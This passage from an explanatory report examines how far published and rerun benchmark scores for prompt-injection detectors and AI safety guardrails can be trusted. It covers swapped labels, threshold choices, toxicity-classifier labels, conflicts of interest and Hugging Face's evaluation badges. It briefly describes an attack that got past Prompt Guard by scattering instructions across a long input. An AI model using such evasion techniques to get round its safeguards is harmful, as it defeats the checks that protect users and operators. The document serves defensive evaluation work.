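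Swapped labels in the test software are a more likely cause. In the sixth area, Python programming, InjecGuard flagged 0.88% of the harmless prompts. In two of the other five, it flagged 99.12%, which is exactly 100% minus 0.88%. The results for fmops also suggest swapped labels. Li and Liu found that this detector flags almost everything, while Kholkar and Ahuja report that it flagged nothing in any area. If the labels were swapped, InjecGuard's real result in those five areas was close to perfect.

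Kholkar and Ahuja also trained a detector, CaptureGuard, on prompts made in the same way as their test. It caught at least 99.8% of their attacks and flagged at most 2% of their harmless prompts. It did worse on other data, flagging 21% of the harmless prompts in NotInject and catching only 55% of the injections in another team's set.

### One detector in several tests

Protect AI's second detector allows a cleaner comparison because several teams have run the same model. One of the tests used LLM Guard, a toolkit that filters the prompts and responses of AI applications and uses this model to look for injections. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) compared LLM Guard with detectors they had trained themselves.

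The evaluation used a standard set of 3,986 prompts, half of them injections, and a harder set that paired 339 injections with the 339 harmless prompts from NotInject. On the harder set, the detector caught no attacks at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Test | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Liu, ordinary benign prompts | 49% | 14% |
| Li and Liu, NotInject | no attacks in this set | 43% |
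| Kholkar and Ahuja, six areas | 69–85% | 27–82% |
| Akinrele and Gowda, standard set | 33% | 5% (fixed in advance) |
| Akinrele and Gowda, hard set | 0% | 1% (fixed in advance) |

astoreyai's test on deepset's prompts, mentioned earlier, adds a recall of 37%. So the model's recall has been anywhere from zero to 85%, although its weights were the same each time.

The detector caught none of the 339 attacks because a false positive rate of 1% allows only three false alarms among 339 harmless prompts, and staying within that limit required a threshold higher than any attack's score. Even with a limit of 5%, or 16 false alarms, it caught only one attack. It evidently gave many of the harmless imitations higher scores than the real injections.

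This is a much stricter condition than a 1% false positive rate in normal use. Real traffic contains few sentences that resemble attacks, so an application could use a lower threshold and catch more attacks while keeping false alarms at 1%. On the standard set, which gives a better idea of performance in normal use, the detector caught a third of the attacks at a 5% false positive rate, better than the leading detectors that Akinrele and Gowda had trained.

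The threshold explains only part of the problem. Akinrele and Gowda also scored the detector at a threshold chosen to give a good balance of errors. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for attacks and for benign prompts, was 0.72 on the standard set and 0.45 on the hard one, where tossing a coin would give about 0.5.

A simple classifier that used only word frequencies, trained on 694 prompts, still reached a macro-F1 of 0.81 on the hard set. Part of that score may come from recognizing which collection a prompt came from instead of whether it was an attack, since all the attacks came from one collection and all the harmless prompts from another.

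A user could reasonably pick Protect AI's detector based on the standard test alone, but would reject it based on the hard test alone. The standard test is probably closer to real use for a filter on ordinary chat messages, while the hard test may be closer for an assistant that security researchers use to discuss injections all day.

### Separating the causes

When an outsider's score differs from the publisher's, the test text, threshold, task and amount of leakage have usually all changed at once. Akinrele and Gowda controlled the training of their own detectors, which helps separate the effects of these changes. They filtered out texts that appeared in both the training data and the outside tests, and they chose each threshold on validation data before looking at those tests.

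One of their detectors, a fine-tuned version of the language model RoBERTa, had an AUC of 0.98 and a macro-F1 of 0.95 on familiar data. On the standard injection set, these fell to 0.84 and 0.64. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, and the filter should have removed copied prompts, so the fall in AUC is mostly due to distribution shift.

RoBERTa's macro-F1 also fell because its old threshold no longer suited the new text. A simpler detector had a lower AUC on the same set (0.80) but a higher macro-F1 (0.72), so RoBERTa ranked the prompts better but classified them worse. A user could recover some of the lost macro-F1 by choosing a new threshold on local data, but this would not improve the ranking.

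When a rerun changes the task, the tool's mistakes show signs of it. For example, if most of the "attacks" a guardrail missed are refund requests, the guardrail and the test are based on different definitions of harmful, and neither retraining nor a new threshold is clearly the right response. To check this, someone has to read the missed cases one by one, and few reruns publish them.

Leakage is the hardest for outsiders to measure. In HiveTraceLab's audit, removing the overlapping prompts usually lowered scores far less than leaving whole datasets out of training lowered the scores of Fomin's classifiers. The tools and tests differ, but together the results suggest that familiarity with a dataset's style inflates scores more than copied prompts do.

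Testing Qwen3Guard on new prompts written in the blunt style of the old benchmarks, with no research or business framing, would help show whether memorized prompts explain its 91%. If it caught the new prompts about as often as the public ones, memorization could not explain the score. Young's set includes only ten direct requests for harm, which is too few to tell.

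## How far can the reruns themselves be trusted?

A tool can score low in a rerun because the person running it swapped the labels, as Kholkar and Ahuja probably did with InjecGuard, or gave the tool a job outside its purpose. Reruns need the same scrutiny as model cards, and some of the most striking results turn out to be unreliable when checked.

### Labels from another classifier

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 open guardrails on 79,331 samples. A 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard (called "Qwen Guard" in the paper) caught the most unsafe content, at 84%. Llama Guard 4 caught 33% and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard caught 25%.

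These percentages are only as reliable as the benchmark's labels. About 85% of the samples, including every safe one, come from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of text for studying toxic language. Perspective API, an online service that rates text for toxicity, had scored each text for qualities such as threats and profanity. Harsh and colleagues counted a text as unsafe if its highest score was above 0.5. So for most of the benchmark, recall measures how often a guardrail agrees with another classifier.

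More than half of the 67,521 texts would change label if the cutoff moved from 0.4 to 0.6. At 0.4, 51,102 would count as unsafe, and at 0.6 only 13,589 would.

Harsh and colleagues point out that the top three guardrails stay the same at every cutoff from 0.3 to 0.7. The order below them is less stable, and one tool falls from fourth by recall at 0.3 to tenth at 0.7. Harsh and colleagues justify 0.5 by saying that F1 peaks there, but in their own results it peaks at 0.4 for all five leading guardrails. The highest F1 would be a poor reason to pick a cutoff anyway, because it means choosing the labels that make the tools look best.

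The scores also depend on when they were generated. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) describes a second scoring of the same collection in February 2023. The number of prompts with a toxicity score above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676.

The labels also may not describe the text that the guardrails saw. RealToxicityPrompts divides each text into a prompt and a continuation. Harsh and colleagues averaged the scores of the two, but write that they evaluated only prompts. If so, a text with a mild opening (0.2) and a vile ending (0.9) would average 0.55 and count as unsafe, and a guardrail that saw only the opening would be marked wrong for passing it. BeaverTails, the source of another 11,553 unsafe samples, may have a similar problem. The Qwen team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) uses it to test how guardrails classify responses, not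 prompts.

On RealToxicityPrompts alone, a tool that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.637, higher than nine of the 14 guardrails. Either most of these guardrails are nearly useless on such text, or the dataset's labels don't match what the guardrails are supposed to flag. The results for EthicalEye, a toxicity detector, favor the second explanation. It had the third-best F1 on this dataset, where the labels come from a toxicity score, but caught only 7% of the harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark.

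Harsh and colleagues acknowledge that taking all the safe samples from one collection could bias the results. This choice also means their benchmark can't show how often a guardrail would block ordinary requests to a chatbot.

### What counts as a flag

Qwen Guard has three verdicts: safe, unsafe and controversial. The Qwen team uses "controversial" for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or on the application's rules. Harsh and colleagues needed a yes-or-no answer, so they counted "controversial" as unsafe. They also report the scores with it counted as safe, so readers can see the effect of this choice.

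| Qwen Guard | "Controversial" counts as safe | "Controversial" counts as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 46.75% | 83.97% |
| Precision | 89.12% | 68.79% |
| False positive rate (calculated from the other two) | 6.9% | 46.0% |
| Rank by recall | 10th of 14 | 1st of 14 |

Both choices, which the Qwen team calls loose and strict mode, are legitimate. Harsh and colleagues prefer strict mode because they consider a missed harm worse than a false alarm. But they rank the guardrails by recall, and a tool that flagged everything would come first in that ranking. Other guardrails could also have caught more with a more sensitive setting. DuoGuard, for example, flags a text if any of its 12 category scores exceeds 0.5, and a lower threshold would have raised its recall.

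Harsh and colleagues excluded verdicts that software couldn't read, which raises a similar question. A guardrail called GuardReasoner had a recall of 0.9860 on StrongREJECT, a set of 154 forbidden requests. Only 141 caught out of 143 gives that figure, so the other 11 requests apparently got no readable verdict. If an application let such requests through, the guardrail's recall in use would be 91.6%.

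The false alarm counts are also uncertain. A chart of each guardrail's errors disagrees with the main results for 13 of the 14 tools. Llama Guard's false alarms make up 12.1% of all samples in the chart, but its stated precision and recall imply 5.0%.

### Tools tested on someone else's task

Two of the 14 tools have a much narrower purpose than detecting unsafe content. *Polite Guard* grades the tone of a text as polite, somewhat polite, neutral or impolite, typically for customer service. Harsh and colleagues treated "impolite" as unsafe and the other three grades as safe. A request for help with a poisoning can be worded politely, so it's unsurprising that the tool caught only 17 of the 103 HarmBench requests. This result doesn't show how well it grades politeness. It is also the tool that moved from fourth to tenth place when the cutoff changed.

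MetaHateBERT, a hate-speech detector, came last with a recall of 15.8%. Harsh and colleagues conclude that general-purpose guardrails outperform specialized ones, but seven of the benchmark's eight categories are not hate speech. That only partly explains the low score, because the tool's recall in the hate-speech category was only 20%. The 20% figure is itself uncertain because the categories probably include safe text. The counts for the eight unsafe categories add up to 78,380, although the benchmark has only 43,393 unsafe samples.

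General-purpose guardrails can also differ in what they are built to flag. In the Qwen team's tests, WildGuard had an F1 of 89.4% on prompts from the Aegis benchmark and 72.1% on OpenAI's moderation benchmark. The Qwen team attributes the gap to differing safety policies, since WildGuard's suits Aegis but is too strict for OpenAI's labels. *GuardSet-X* (2025) criticizes existing guardrail benchmarks for using improvised risk categories with no basis in standard safety policies. A guardrail's rank can therefore depend on how closely a benchmark's categories match its own.

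### An impossible score for an injection detector

*GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) reports the worst result, a maximum F1 of 0.000 for Protect AI's second detector on the 200 items of JBB-Behaviors, part of a jailbreak benchmark. The paper calls this "a complete failure to generalize".

The items are requests for harmful or harmless things, which *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025) describes as unsafe behaviors paired with safe, everyday ones. A plain request for something harmful doesn't try to override an AI system's instructions, so it isn't a prompt injection. Protect AI's detector flagged none of the harmful requests and about 1% of the harmless ones, which is close to ideal for an injection detector because the set contains no injections. *PromptShield* (2025) criticizes some detectors for confusing jailbreaks with injections,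 and a test can make a similar mistake by expecting an injection detector to flag harmful requests.

The score is also mathematically impossible if half the items are harmful, as the paired design suggests. Neves and colleagues don't state the balance, but their results for their own detector, GuardNet, reveal it. GuardNet had a recall of 0.85, a false positive rate of 0.53 and an F1 of 0.714. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, it would have caught 85, missed 15 and raised 53 false alarms:

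F1 = 2 × 85 / (2 × 85 + 15 + 53) = 170 / 238 = 0.714

If only 40% of the items were harmful, the same error rates would give an F1 of about 0.64, while 60% would give 0.77. The figures for deepset's detector also fit an even split.

Neves and colleagues describe their maximum as the best F1 from trying different thresholds. A full search must include a threshold below every score, where the detector flags everything. It then catches all 100 harmful requests and raises 100 false alarms, for an F1 of 200 / 300 = 0.667, so no detector's maximum can be lower than that. The 0.137 that Neves and colleagues report for another detector, jackhhao-jailbreak, is also impossible.

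The search probably never reached a low enough threshold. *PIDS-Bench* found that the best threshold for one published detector was 0.002, which a search starting at 0.05 would have missed. Protect AI's detector had an AUC of 0.600, so its scores separated the two kinds of request slightly better than chance. By contrast, an early version of GuardNet had a maximum F1 of exactly 0.667, the same score it would get by flagging every request.

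Errors in the same table don't all favor GuardNet. The language model Llama 3.1 8B has a recall of 0.91 and a false positive rate of 0.08, which would give an F1 of 0.915 on an evenly split set, but the table lists 0.807.

GuardNet's own score is less impressive than its third place suggests. Its F1 of 0.714 is only 0.047 higher than it would get by flagging every request, and it blocked more than half of the harmless ones. Neves and colleagues found the threshold that produced this score by searching on the test itself, though they call the test blind.

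#### The contamination claim

Protect AI's detector had an F1 of 1.000 on another test, and Neves and colleagues interpret the drop to 0.000 as evidence of memorization. But the 1.000 comes from 50 private texts that a language model wrote for Neves's team, so Protect AI is unlikely to have trained on them. Neves and colleagues acknowledge that the language model may have repeated well-known attack phrases, but they don't report searching for matching text in any training data.

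A simpler explanation for the drop is that the 50 texts include prompt injections, which the detector is supposed to catch, while JBB-Behaviors has none. The perfect score is also weak evidence of anything unusual, because a detector with a true error rate of 7% could get 50 texts right by luck. Neves and colleagues describe the small set as a feasibility check that can't support statistical claims. This comparison therefore doesn't show that Protect AI's detector memorized public attacks, though it may have memorized some.

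### Missing instructions

Even with the right data and labels, a rerun can fail because the tester didn't run the model as its publisher intended. The best-documented case involves embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can compare meanings. MTEB, a benchmark for these models, has a public leaderboard that used to take scores from Hugging Face model cards. *Maintaining MTEB* (Chung, Kerboua et al., 2025) describes how the maintainers replaced those scores with verified results.

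The BGE models did significantly worse in the maintainers' tests than their publisher had reported because the software failed to add a prefix, a short piece of text, to the input. Once the maintainers supported prefixes, they could reproduce the published scores, which showed that the reruns had been wrong.

Prefixes weren't the only thing a rerun could miss. The E5 models expect "query:" before a search query and "passage:" before a document. Some models need an instruction on the query alone, while others need it on both texts. jina-v3 has a setting that loads different weights for different tasks. A model may run without these and give no error message, but its results will be worse.

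Guardrails have similar requirements. Meta's *Prompt Guard* page says the detector reads up to 512 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, and recommends splitting longer prompts into segments. A tester who cut off long prompts instead would miss any attack after that point and might blame the detector. Splitting doesn't fix everything, though. Neves and colleagues cite an attack that got past the second version of Prompt Guard every time by scattering its instructions across a long input, which is a weakness of the tool itself.

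An odd result can point to a setup problem. Qwen Guard caught all 103 HarmBench requests but only 84 of the 154 in StrongREJECT, where five other guardrails caught every one. Harsh and colleagues suggest that biases specific to the dataset caused the misses. An error in reading Qwen Guard's answers could also explain them, and someone would have to look at the 70 missed requests to find out.

Reproducing a score doesn't prove that the test was fair, because a rerun on the same data repeats any leakage. Chung and colleagues therefore calculate a "zero-shot score" for each embedding model:

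zero-shot score = 1 − (benchmark datasets the model trained on / all benchmark datasets)

The model e5-mistral-7b-instruct scores 95%, meaning it trained on about 5% of the benchmark's datasets. At first, the leaderboard showed only models that scored 100% or had unknown training data. This hid models whose publishers admitted training on a benchmark dataset, but not models whose publishers disclosed nothing. The maintainers dropped the rule after users objected.

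### Who ran the test

Many reruns come from people with their own tool to promote. Neves and colleagues all work at Quickium Technology, which is developing GuardNet for its security product. Their affiliations are on the first page, so readers can take this interest into account. HiveTraceLab ranked its own guardrail against 34 others, partly on its own test sets.

astoreyai's case is more modest. The card compares a fine-tuned detector with the Protect AI model it started from, on the dataset used for the fine-tuning, and states the size of each split and the training settings. The original model raised no false alarms in this test, so a lower threshold might have helped it catch more attacks. For other datasets, astoreyai gives results only for a combination of detectors, so readers can't tell whether the fine-tuning made the original model better or worse on other text.

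The Qwen team gave its own guardrail a less obvious advantage. For each benchmark, it took the higher of the strict-mode and loose-mode scores, then averaged those scores. Its largest model, Qwen3Guard-8B, reached 90.0% on English prompts this way, ahead of another guardrail, PolyGuard, at 87.0%. With a single mode throughout, it would have fallen behind PolyGuard, averaging 86.2% in strict mode or 86.3% in loose mode. A note below the table explains the method, but someone who saw only the chart of averages could easily miss it.

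On Chinese prompts, Qwen3Guard-8B leads PolyGuard by 16.7 points, but one of the three datasets is the Qwen team's own collection on politically sensitive topics. Without it, the lead shrinks to 4.9 points. Other publishers may not have trained their guardrails to treat those topics as unsafe.

#### A partnership with a guardrail publisher

Outside testers can also have ties to publishers. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, which compares guardrails on 7,232 prompts from three public datasets, is marked "In partnership with NVIDIA". NVIDIA publishes several of the guardrails compared, including the one described in its *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model*.

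Artificial Analysis says that it did the analysis independently, in line with its usual practice. It doesn't explain what the partnership involved, such as whether NVIDIA paid for the work or had a say in choosing the datasets. NVIDIA also has more entries than most publishers, because some of its models appear in several versions or modes. This gives it a better chance of having one near the top.

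Artificial Analysis, however, discloses far more about its method than most testers. It names the datasets, gives the number of prompts from each and prints the instructions it wrote or took from publishers. For most guardrails it used the publisher's format. Three families, gpt-oss-safeguard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma, need the user to supply a safety policy, so the firm wrote one for each. The wording can change a score considerably, as Young found with a smaller ShieldGemma model. Artificial Analysis notes that its policy for ShieldGemma covers more than the four categories Google advertises.

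WildGuard had an advantage unrelated to NVIDIA on one of the three datasets, WildGuardTest, because the Allen Institute for AI published both.

A financial interest is a reason to check a result more carefully, but it doesn't determine whether the result is right. Harsh and colleagues work at Domyn, which published none of the 14 tools they tested, but their benchmark has serious problems. astoreyai had an obvious interest, but the dataset is public, so anyone can repeat the comparison.

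### When a rerun should outweigh the publisher's score

A rerun deserves more weight than the publisher's score when it tests the tool on its intended task, using text closer to the user's own. The rerun should also use labels that people have checked, and its harmful and harmless examples should come from similar sources. Otherwise, a tool can gain or lose points for reasons unrelated to safety.

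The tester should also show that the tool was running properly. The most convincing way is to reproduce a published score before changing the data. The forum user who tested DeshwalX's detector did this before trying sentences that merely mention an attack, so a missing prefix or swapped labels is an unlikely explanation for the high scores those harmless sentences received. If the publisher keeps the test data private, a tester can't reproduce the score but can still follow the published instructions and try a few examples with obvious answers.

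A tester who compares tools should use the same rule to choose every tool's threshold, including that of their own tool. Each tool should score higher than one that flags everything, or the tester should explain why it doesn't. If the tester has a stake in the outcome, publishing the individual verdicts matters even more than publishing the scores, because other people can then check the disputed cases.

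A flawed rerun can still help answer a narrower question. Harsh and colleagues' overall ranking is a poor guide for choosing a guardrail, but their two sets of scores for Qwen Guard show clearly what happens when an application blocks "controversial" content. A faulty rerun also doesn't make the publisher's score correct. The 0.000 for Protect AI's detector is meaningless, but it caught only a third of the attacks in Akinrele and Gowda's standard test, which did consist of injections.

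## Do badges, popularity or shared records show which scores are reliable?

Checking a rerun in detail can take hours, so most people choosing a guardrail would rather look for a badge, a high download count or a database of collected results. Some of these help, but none shows that a detector will catch attacks in a new setting.

### How a score reaches a model's page

For years, the score on a model's page was usually whatever the publisher had typed there. In February 2026, Hugging Face's *Community Evals* (2026) announced a system that lets other people add scores too, partly because model cards, papers and testing platforms often gave different numbers for the same model. The system is in beta and works through small text files, as Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* explains:

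1. The owner of a test dataset adds a file called `eval.yaml`, which names the benchmark's tasks and can specify how to run them. Hugging Face then has to put the dataset on its list of approved benchmarks.
2. Someone tests a model on the benchmark and writes the score in a file for the model's `.eval_results` folder. The file must name the dataset, the task and the score. The date, the dataset version, notes on the setup and a link to the evidence are optional.
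3. The model's publisher can add this file directly. Anyone else opens a pull request, which is a proposed change that the publisher can accept or reject.
4. The score appears on the model's page and on the benchmark's leaderboard. A score from a pull request appears while the request is still open, before the publisher has responded.

If NotInject were an approved benchmark, a user who found that a detector flagged 95% of NotInject's harmless prompts could post that result on the detector's page the same day. But the required entries are too few for a detector, since a file could report that it caught 99% of attacks without giving the threshold or the false positive rate.

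### What the badges attest

A score can carry up to four badges.

| Badge | What it means | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| verified | the test ran on Hugging Face's computing service, Jobs, with the evaluation software Inspect AI | that the test was new to the model or suits the user's purpose |
| community | the score comes from a pull request that is still open | that the submitter ran the test correctly |
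| source | the submitter linked to test logs or another source | that the source supports the score |
| leaderboard | the score links to the benchmark's page | how anyone produced the score |

Only the "verified" badge gives evidence of how the test was run. Hugging Face shows it when the file contains a valid cryptographic token from the test run. That should rule out mistyped or invented scores and errors in a publisher's own test code. It would not catch a mistake in the benchmark itself, such as wrong labels, which would affect every model on the leaderboard.

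The token behind a verified badge shows only that one run took place, although Hugging Face writes that the badges "prove that the results can be reproduced". A generative guardrail that samples its answers at random could score differently on the next run, and the published badge rule doesn't stop a publisher from running the test five times and submitting the best result. Hugging Face's *Accessing Benchmark Leaderboard Data* describes a verified score as "independently verified", but the rule doesn't require anyone other than the publisher to start the run.

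A verified score also depends on how the benchmark marks answers. The example file for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions, uses another language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, to judge whether each answer is right. The badge doesn't show that o3-mini judged the answers correctly. A guardrail benchmark that took its labels from a toxicity classifier would have the same weakness as the one Harsh and colleagues built.

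The badge doesn't show what data a model was trained on either. A detector that had memorized deepset's 116 test prompts could get a perfect score on them in a properly verified run. Hugging Face acknowledges that the system won't stop people from training on test sets, but hopes it will make it easier to see what they tested and how.

The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from many institutions who want to improve how people report test results, uses "verified" differently. According to its *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*, organizations get a "verified checkmark" on the coalition's site by submitting results through their own Hugging Face account. When a company reports on its own guardrail, the checkmark therefore confirms that the score is self-reported.

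### Who can remove a score

A newer version of Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* says that a publisher can remove a community score it disputes by closing the pull request, and the launch post adds that publishers can hide results. Benchmark maintainers can also hide a model from their leaderboard, which removes that benchmark's results from the model's page too.

Publishers have good reason to be able to remove community scores, because anyone can submit one, including a competitor or someone who misread the instructions. If Neves and colleagues had posted their impossible F1 of 0.000 on the page for Protect AI's detector, the company would have been right to take it down. But a publisher can remove an accurate bad score just as easily, so a page without bad scores is weak evidence that nobody got bad results. Closed pull requests normally stay in the page's Community tab, where readers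 can look for them.

A score that an outsider submits by pull request has a "community" badge only while the request is open. Once the publisher accepts the request, the badge disappears, and readers would have to check the file's history or its source link to learn that an outsider supplied the score.

The maintainers of MTEB, the leaderboard for embedding models, check results themselves instead. That takes more work, but publishers on MTEB don't decide which outside results stay up.

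### No approved benchmark for guardrails

In March 2026, OpenEvals' *Official Benchmarks Leaderboard 2026* covered 11 approved benchmarks in math, knowledge, coding, vision, agents and language, but had no safety category. By May, Hugging Face's *Official Benchmarks Leaderboard Schema* mentioned 12 benchmarks. The list is meant to grow, and a guardrail test may have joined it since. Anyone can print the current list by running `list_datasets(benchmark=True)` in Hugging Face's Python library.

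Unless that has changed, a guardrail can't earn a verified badge for catching attacks. A generative guardrail could earn one for answering math questions, but that badge would be irrelevant.

Even after a benchmark is approved, its leaderboard shows only base models by default. Most small detectors are fine-tuned versions of another model, and a detector that declares this could be missing from the ranking unless the benchmark's owner changes the setting. Inspect AI is also designed mainly for models that generate text, so a detector that only outputs a number between 0 and 1 would probably need extra code.

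### A shared database of results

Hugging Face's files record very little about each test. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), a project of the EvalEval Coalition, describes a more detailed common format that records who ran a test, on which model, with what settings, and what the metric means. It can also store the model's answer to every test item. By May 2026, the project's database held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models, collected from sources that used 31 different formats.

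Contributors can copy some of these results to Hugging Face with a converter, which adds a link back to the full record. Before submitting, the converter checks the model's page for existing scores and flags any that differ. It currently handles four benchmarks, all for general knowledge, science or math.

The database keeps conflicting results side by side. For example, it lists scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 for the language model LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The gap came from differences in the testing software. Someone who saw only one score would have no reason to suspect a problem.

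The database checks submissions only for missing fields, wrong data types and similar errors, so a false score in the right format would pass. Many records also lack detail. In 98% of the rows, the service or platform that ran the model is unknown or missing.

#### Rerunning official results

Batzner and colleagues tested what can be learned from such records by rerunning three general language models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, a Stanford project that publishes test results. They compared the new scores with the official ones, both item by item and in total.

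On the Entity-Matching benchmark, the two sets of results had no items in common. Both runs used the same instructions, but a change in the data-processing software had reordered the rows, so the instructions selected different examples. On a reasoning benchmark, the official answers from the model Pythia were all empty and scored zero. In the new run, Pythia gave real answers and scored low but above zero. On a third benchmark, about 92% of the item scores matched, which is consistent with a model that samples its answers at random. A few smaller differences remained unexplained.

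The Pythia case shows that an official score can be the wrong one. The error would have been hard to spot from totals alone, because a zero and a low score both look like the result of a weak model.

Records of individual verdicts would be at least as useful for guardrails. If Kholkar and Ahuja swapped the labels for InjecGuard, comparing their recorded verdicts with another team's would reveal the mistake, because nearly all the verdicts would be reversed. Researchers could also use such records to find out why Qwen Guard missed so many StrongREJECT requests. But the database doesn't require item-level results, and companies with private test sets may not want to publish theirs.

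### What Evaluation Cards found missing

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) present a site that uses this database to show what each result leaves out. They grouped about 102,000 results for 5,816 models into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Of these combinations, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The maximum answer length was missing from 95.6%, and the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, was missing from 93.9%.

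For 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark, both the developer and an outside tester had reported results. The outside testers' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained none. A figure of exactly 0.0% suggests that the way the data was collected played a part, as it may have when Erfan and colleagues' tool found no metrics in any model card. Some developers may have given the settings in a paper or blog post that the database didn't capture.

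Outside checks were also rare. Of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, 98.2% had results from only one party. When several parties had reported results, scores differed by more than the site's 5% threshold in 7.2% of pairs. Scores differed by that much in 51.9% of 181 groups in which different organizations had reported the same metric. The 7.2% rate is probably so much lower because many of those pairs had no matching metrics to compare.

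The 51.9% suggests that sources can't be assumed to agree, even about models that get a lot of attention. It isn't an error rate, because a gap between two scores doesn't show which one is wrong. The database also over-represents leading models and English-language tests.

The EvalEval Coalition tells developers that the site treats a published score as a claim, and a missing detail as a claim they deliberately chose not to make. Treating scores as claims is a sensible way to read a model card, but treating every gap as deliberate is too strong, because software generates many cards and may leave gaps the publisher never noticed.

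#### What carries over to guardrails

These percentages describe general language models and shouldn't be applied to guardrails. The site's test of whether a result can be repeated doesn't transfer well either. A small classifier has no temperature or maximum answer length, so its record would look incomplete even if the publisher had disclosed everything. If someone filled in those fields, the record could look complete while omitting the threshold, which matters much more for a detector.

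Detectors are easier to check than chatbots in one respect, because a classifier normally gives the same text the same score every time. Two people who run the same version on the same prompts, with the same threshold, should get almost exactly the same result. On deepset's 116 test prompts, a 5-point gap would mean about six different verdicts. Random sampling could explain that gap for a chatbot, but for a classifier it would suggest a difference in the setup.

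### Comparing like with like

Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail software has a registry specifically for guardrail scores. Its documentation page *Benchmarks & Model Cards* states that two scores are comparable only if they come from the same dataset and five details of the test match. Earlier results show why each detail matters.

| Must match | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| Dataset revision | rescoring RealToxicityPrompts nearly halved the number of toxic prompts |
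| Label mapping | Qwen Guard's recall nearly doubles if "controversial" counts as unsafe |
| Metric | on one test, a RoBERTa detector had a much higher AUC than macro-F1 |
| Threshold rule | PIGuard caught most injections at one threshold and almost none at another |
| Harness (the testing software) | BGE embedding models scored too low until the software added the right prefix |

The software enforces the rule by never putting scores from different groups in the same ranked column. It shows a missing score as a dash instead of a zero, and labels each number as published elsewhere or measured by Mozilla.ai's own test program. This rule would prevent the widely differing results for Protect AI's second detector from being combined into one misleading average.

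This is the most useful of the systems described here for someone comparing guardrails, but it is so strict that many published scores will have nothing to be compared with. Most of the detector cards examined earlier don't state the threshold clearly, so their scores can't go into a comparison group unless someone guesses the missing details.

The rule may also have a loophole. In the page's example, a score copied from a model card has its harness listed as "published:model-card". Two scores with that label would match, even though each publisher probably used its own code. Scores that Mozilla.ai measured with one version of its test program are safer to compare.

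#### The contamination mark

The registry can also mark a score as contaminated. In the page's example, deepset's detector has an F1 of 0.91 on deepset's own dataset, with a note that deepset trained on it. The mark is only a yes or no, so it doesn't distinguish training on the test prompts themselves from training on other prompts in the same dataset, although the first is a much more serious problem.

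Someone also has to know about the contamination to mark it, so a score without the mark isn't necessarily clean.

The example also shows that a comparison rule can't catch a wrong number. It cites deepset's model card as the source of the 0.91, but that card reports an accuracy of 0.9914, or one error in 116 prompts. With about 60 attacks in the test, one error gives an F1 of about 0.99, while an F1 of 0.91 would take about ten errors. The 0.91 may be a placeholder in sample code. If it were a real entry, the software would accept it and sort it into the correct group.

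### Downloads and likes

Kadasi and colleagues found only a weak link between downloads and performance in 500 sentiment models. One reason may be that people don't always compare models before downloading one. For instance, LLM Guard uses Protect AI's second detector, so people who install the toolkit may download the detector without considering alternatives.

Popularity on the hub also changes quickly. *What do we know about Hugging Face?* (Jones, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) compared the 1,000 most-downloaded models at four dates between June 2022 and April 2024. About half of the list changed each time. Across the four dates, 2,535 different models appeared on it, compared with 1,127 packages on the equivalent lists for NPM, a library of JavaScript software. The hub has grown a lot since then, so the current rate may be different. Still, a detector could have a high download count because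 it was one of the first available, and drop off the list a few months later.

Jones and colleagues also found that people built only slightly more new models on popular models than on less popular ones. On the trend line, a model with ten times the downloads had about 1.4 times as many direct descendants. Developers choosing a model to build on apparently looked at more than its popularity.

Likes are even harder to interpret. A user can like a model without downloading it or giving a reason. Jones and colleagues used likes as one measure of popularity, but they didn't test whether liked models performed better.

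### Full documentation

Popular models tend to have fuller documentation. Jones and colleagues started with 15,000 models that each had more than 50 downloads a month, then compared the 1,000 most popular with the 1,000 least popular. They had ChatGPT-4 check each model's card for five sections, including one on evaluation, and added a score for the amount of metadata. The popular models scored significantly higher.

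The study measured documentation "quality" by completeness, so an evaluation section with a false score counted as much as one with a correct score. The comparison also left out the hub's least-used models. The cutoff would have excluded the three detector cards with 18 to 25 monthly downloads, for example.

Jones and colleagues warn that the link between documentation and popularity is a correlation. Good documentation may attract users, but a model could also become popular because it works well and get better documentation later. Large companies may also have more staff to write model cards and more customers to download their models.

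Full documentation is still worth looking for because it lets readers check the score. The card for thirtyninetythree's detector included enough detail to show that its numbers are inconsistent. A card that said only "98% accurate" would have looked less suspicious, so a user who avoided every card with a visible problem could end up choosing the ones with the least information.

### What other users report

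One advantage of a popular model is that more people may have tried it and written about the results. *When Models Meet Users* analyzed 662 discussion threads about 38 general language and multimodal models on Hugging Face. Only 12 were about benchmarks, and in about half of those, users couldn't reproduce a reported score. One user got 66.64 where the published accuracy was 68.4. Another got 20.2 on a test of questions about images and asked the publisher for the script it had used.

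Twelve threads are too few to estimate how often published scores fail, and people are more likely to post when something goes wrong. The second user had written their own instructions for the model, so a difference in wording could explain the low result. The threads do show that some people try to repeat published scores and that missing test scripts make this harder.

Most users wrote about something else, such as getting permission to download a model or making it run. Even among the 1,280 models the researchers started with, which ranked highly for likes, downloads or recent attention, only 60 had at least 50 discussion threads. A small detector may have none, which could mean that it works well or that nobody has checked.

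A detailed thread can be more informative than thousands of downloads. For example, the forum user who tested DeshwalX's detector listed sentences that other people can try in a few minutes.

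## How can a user test a published score before relying on it?

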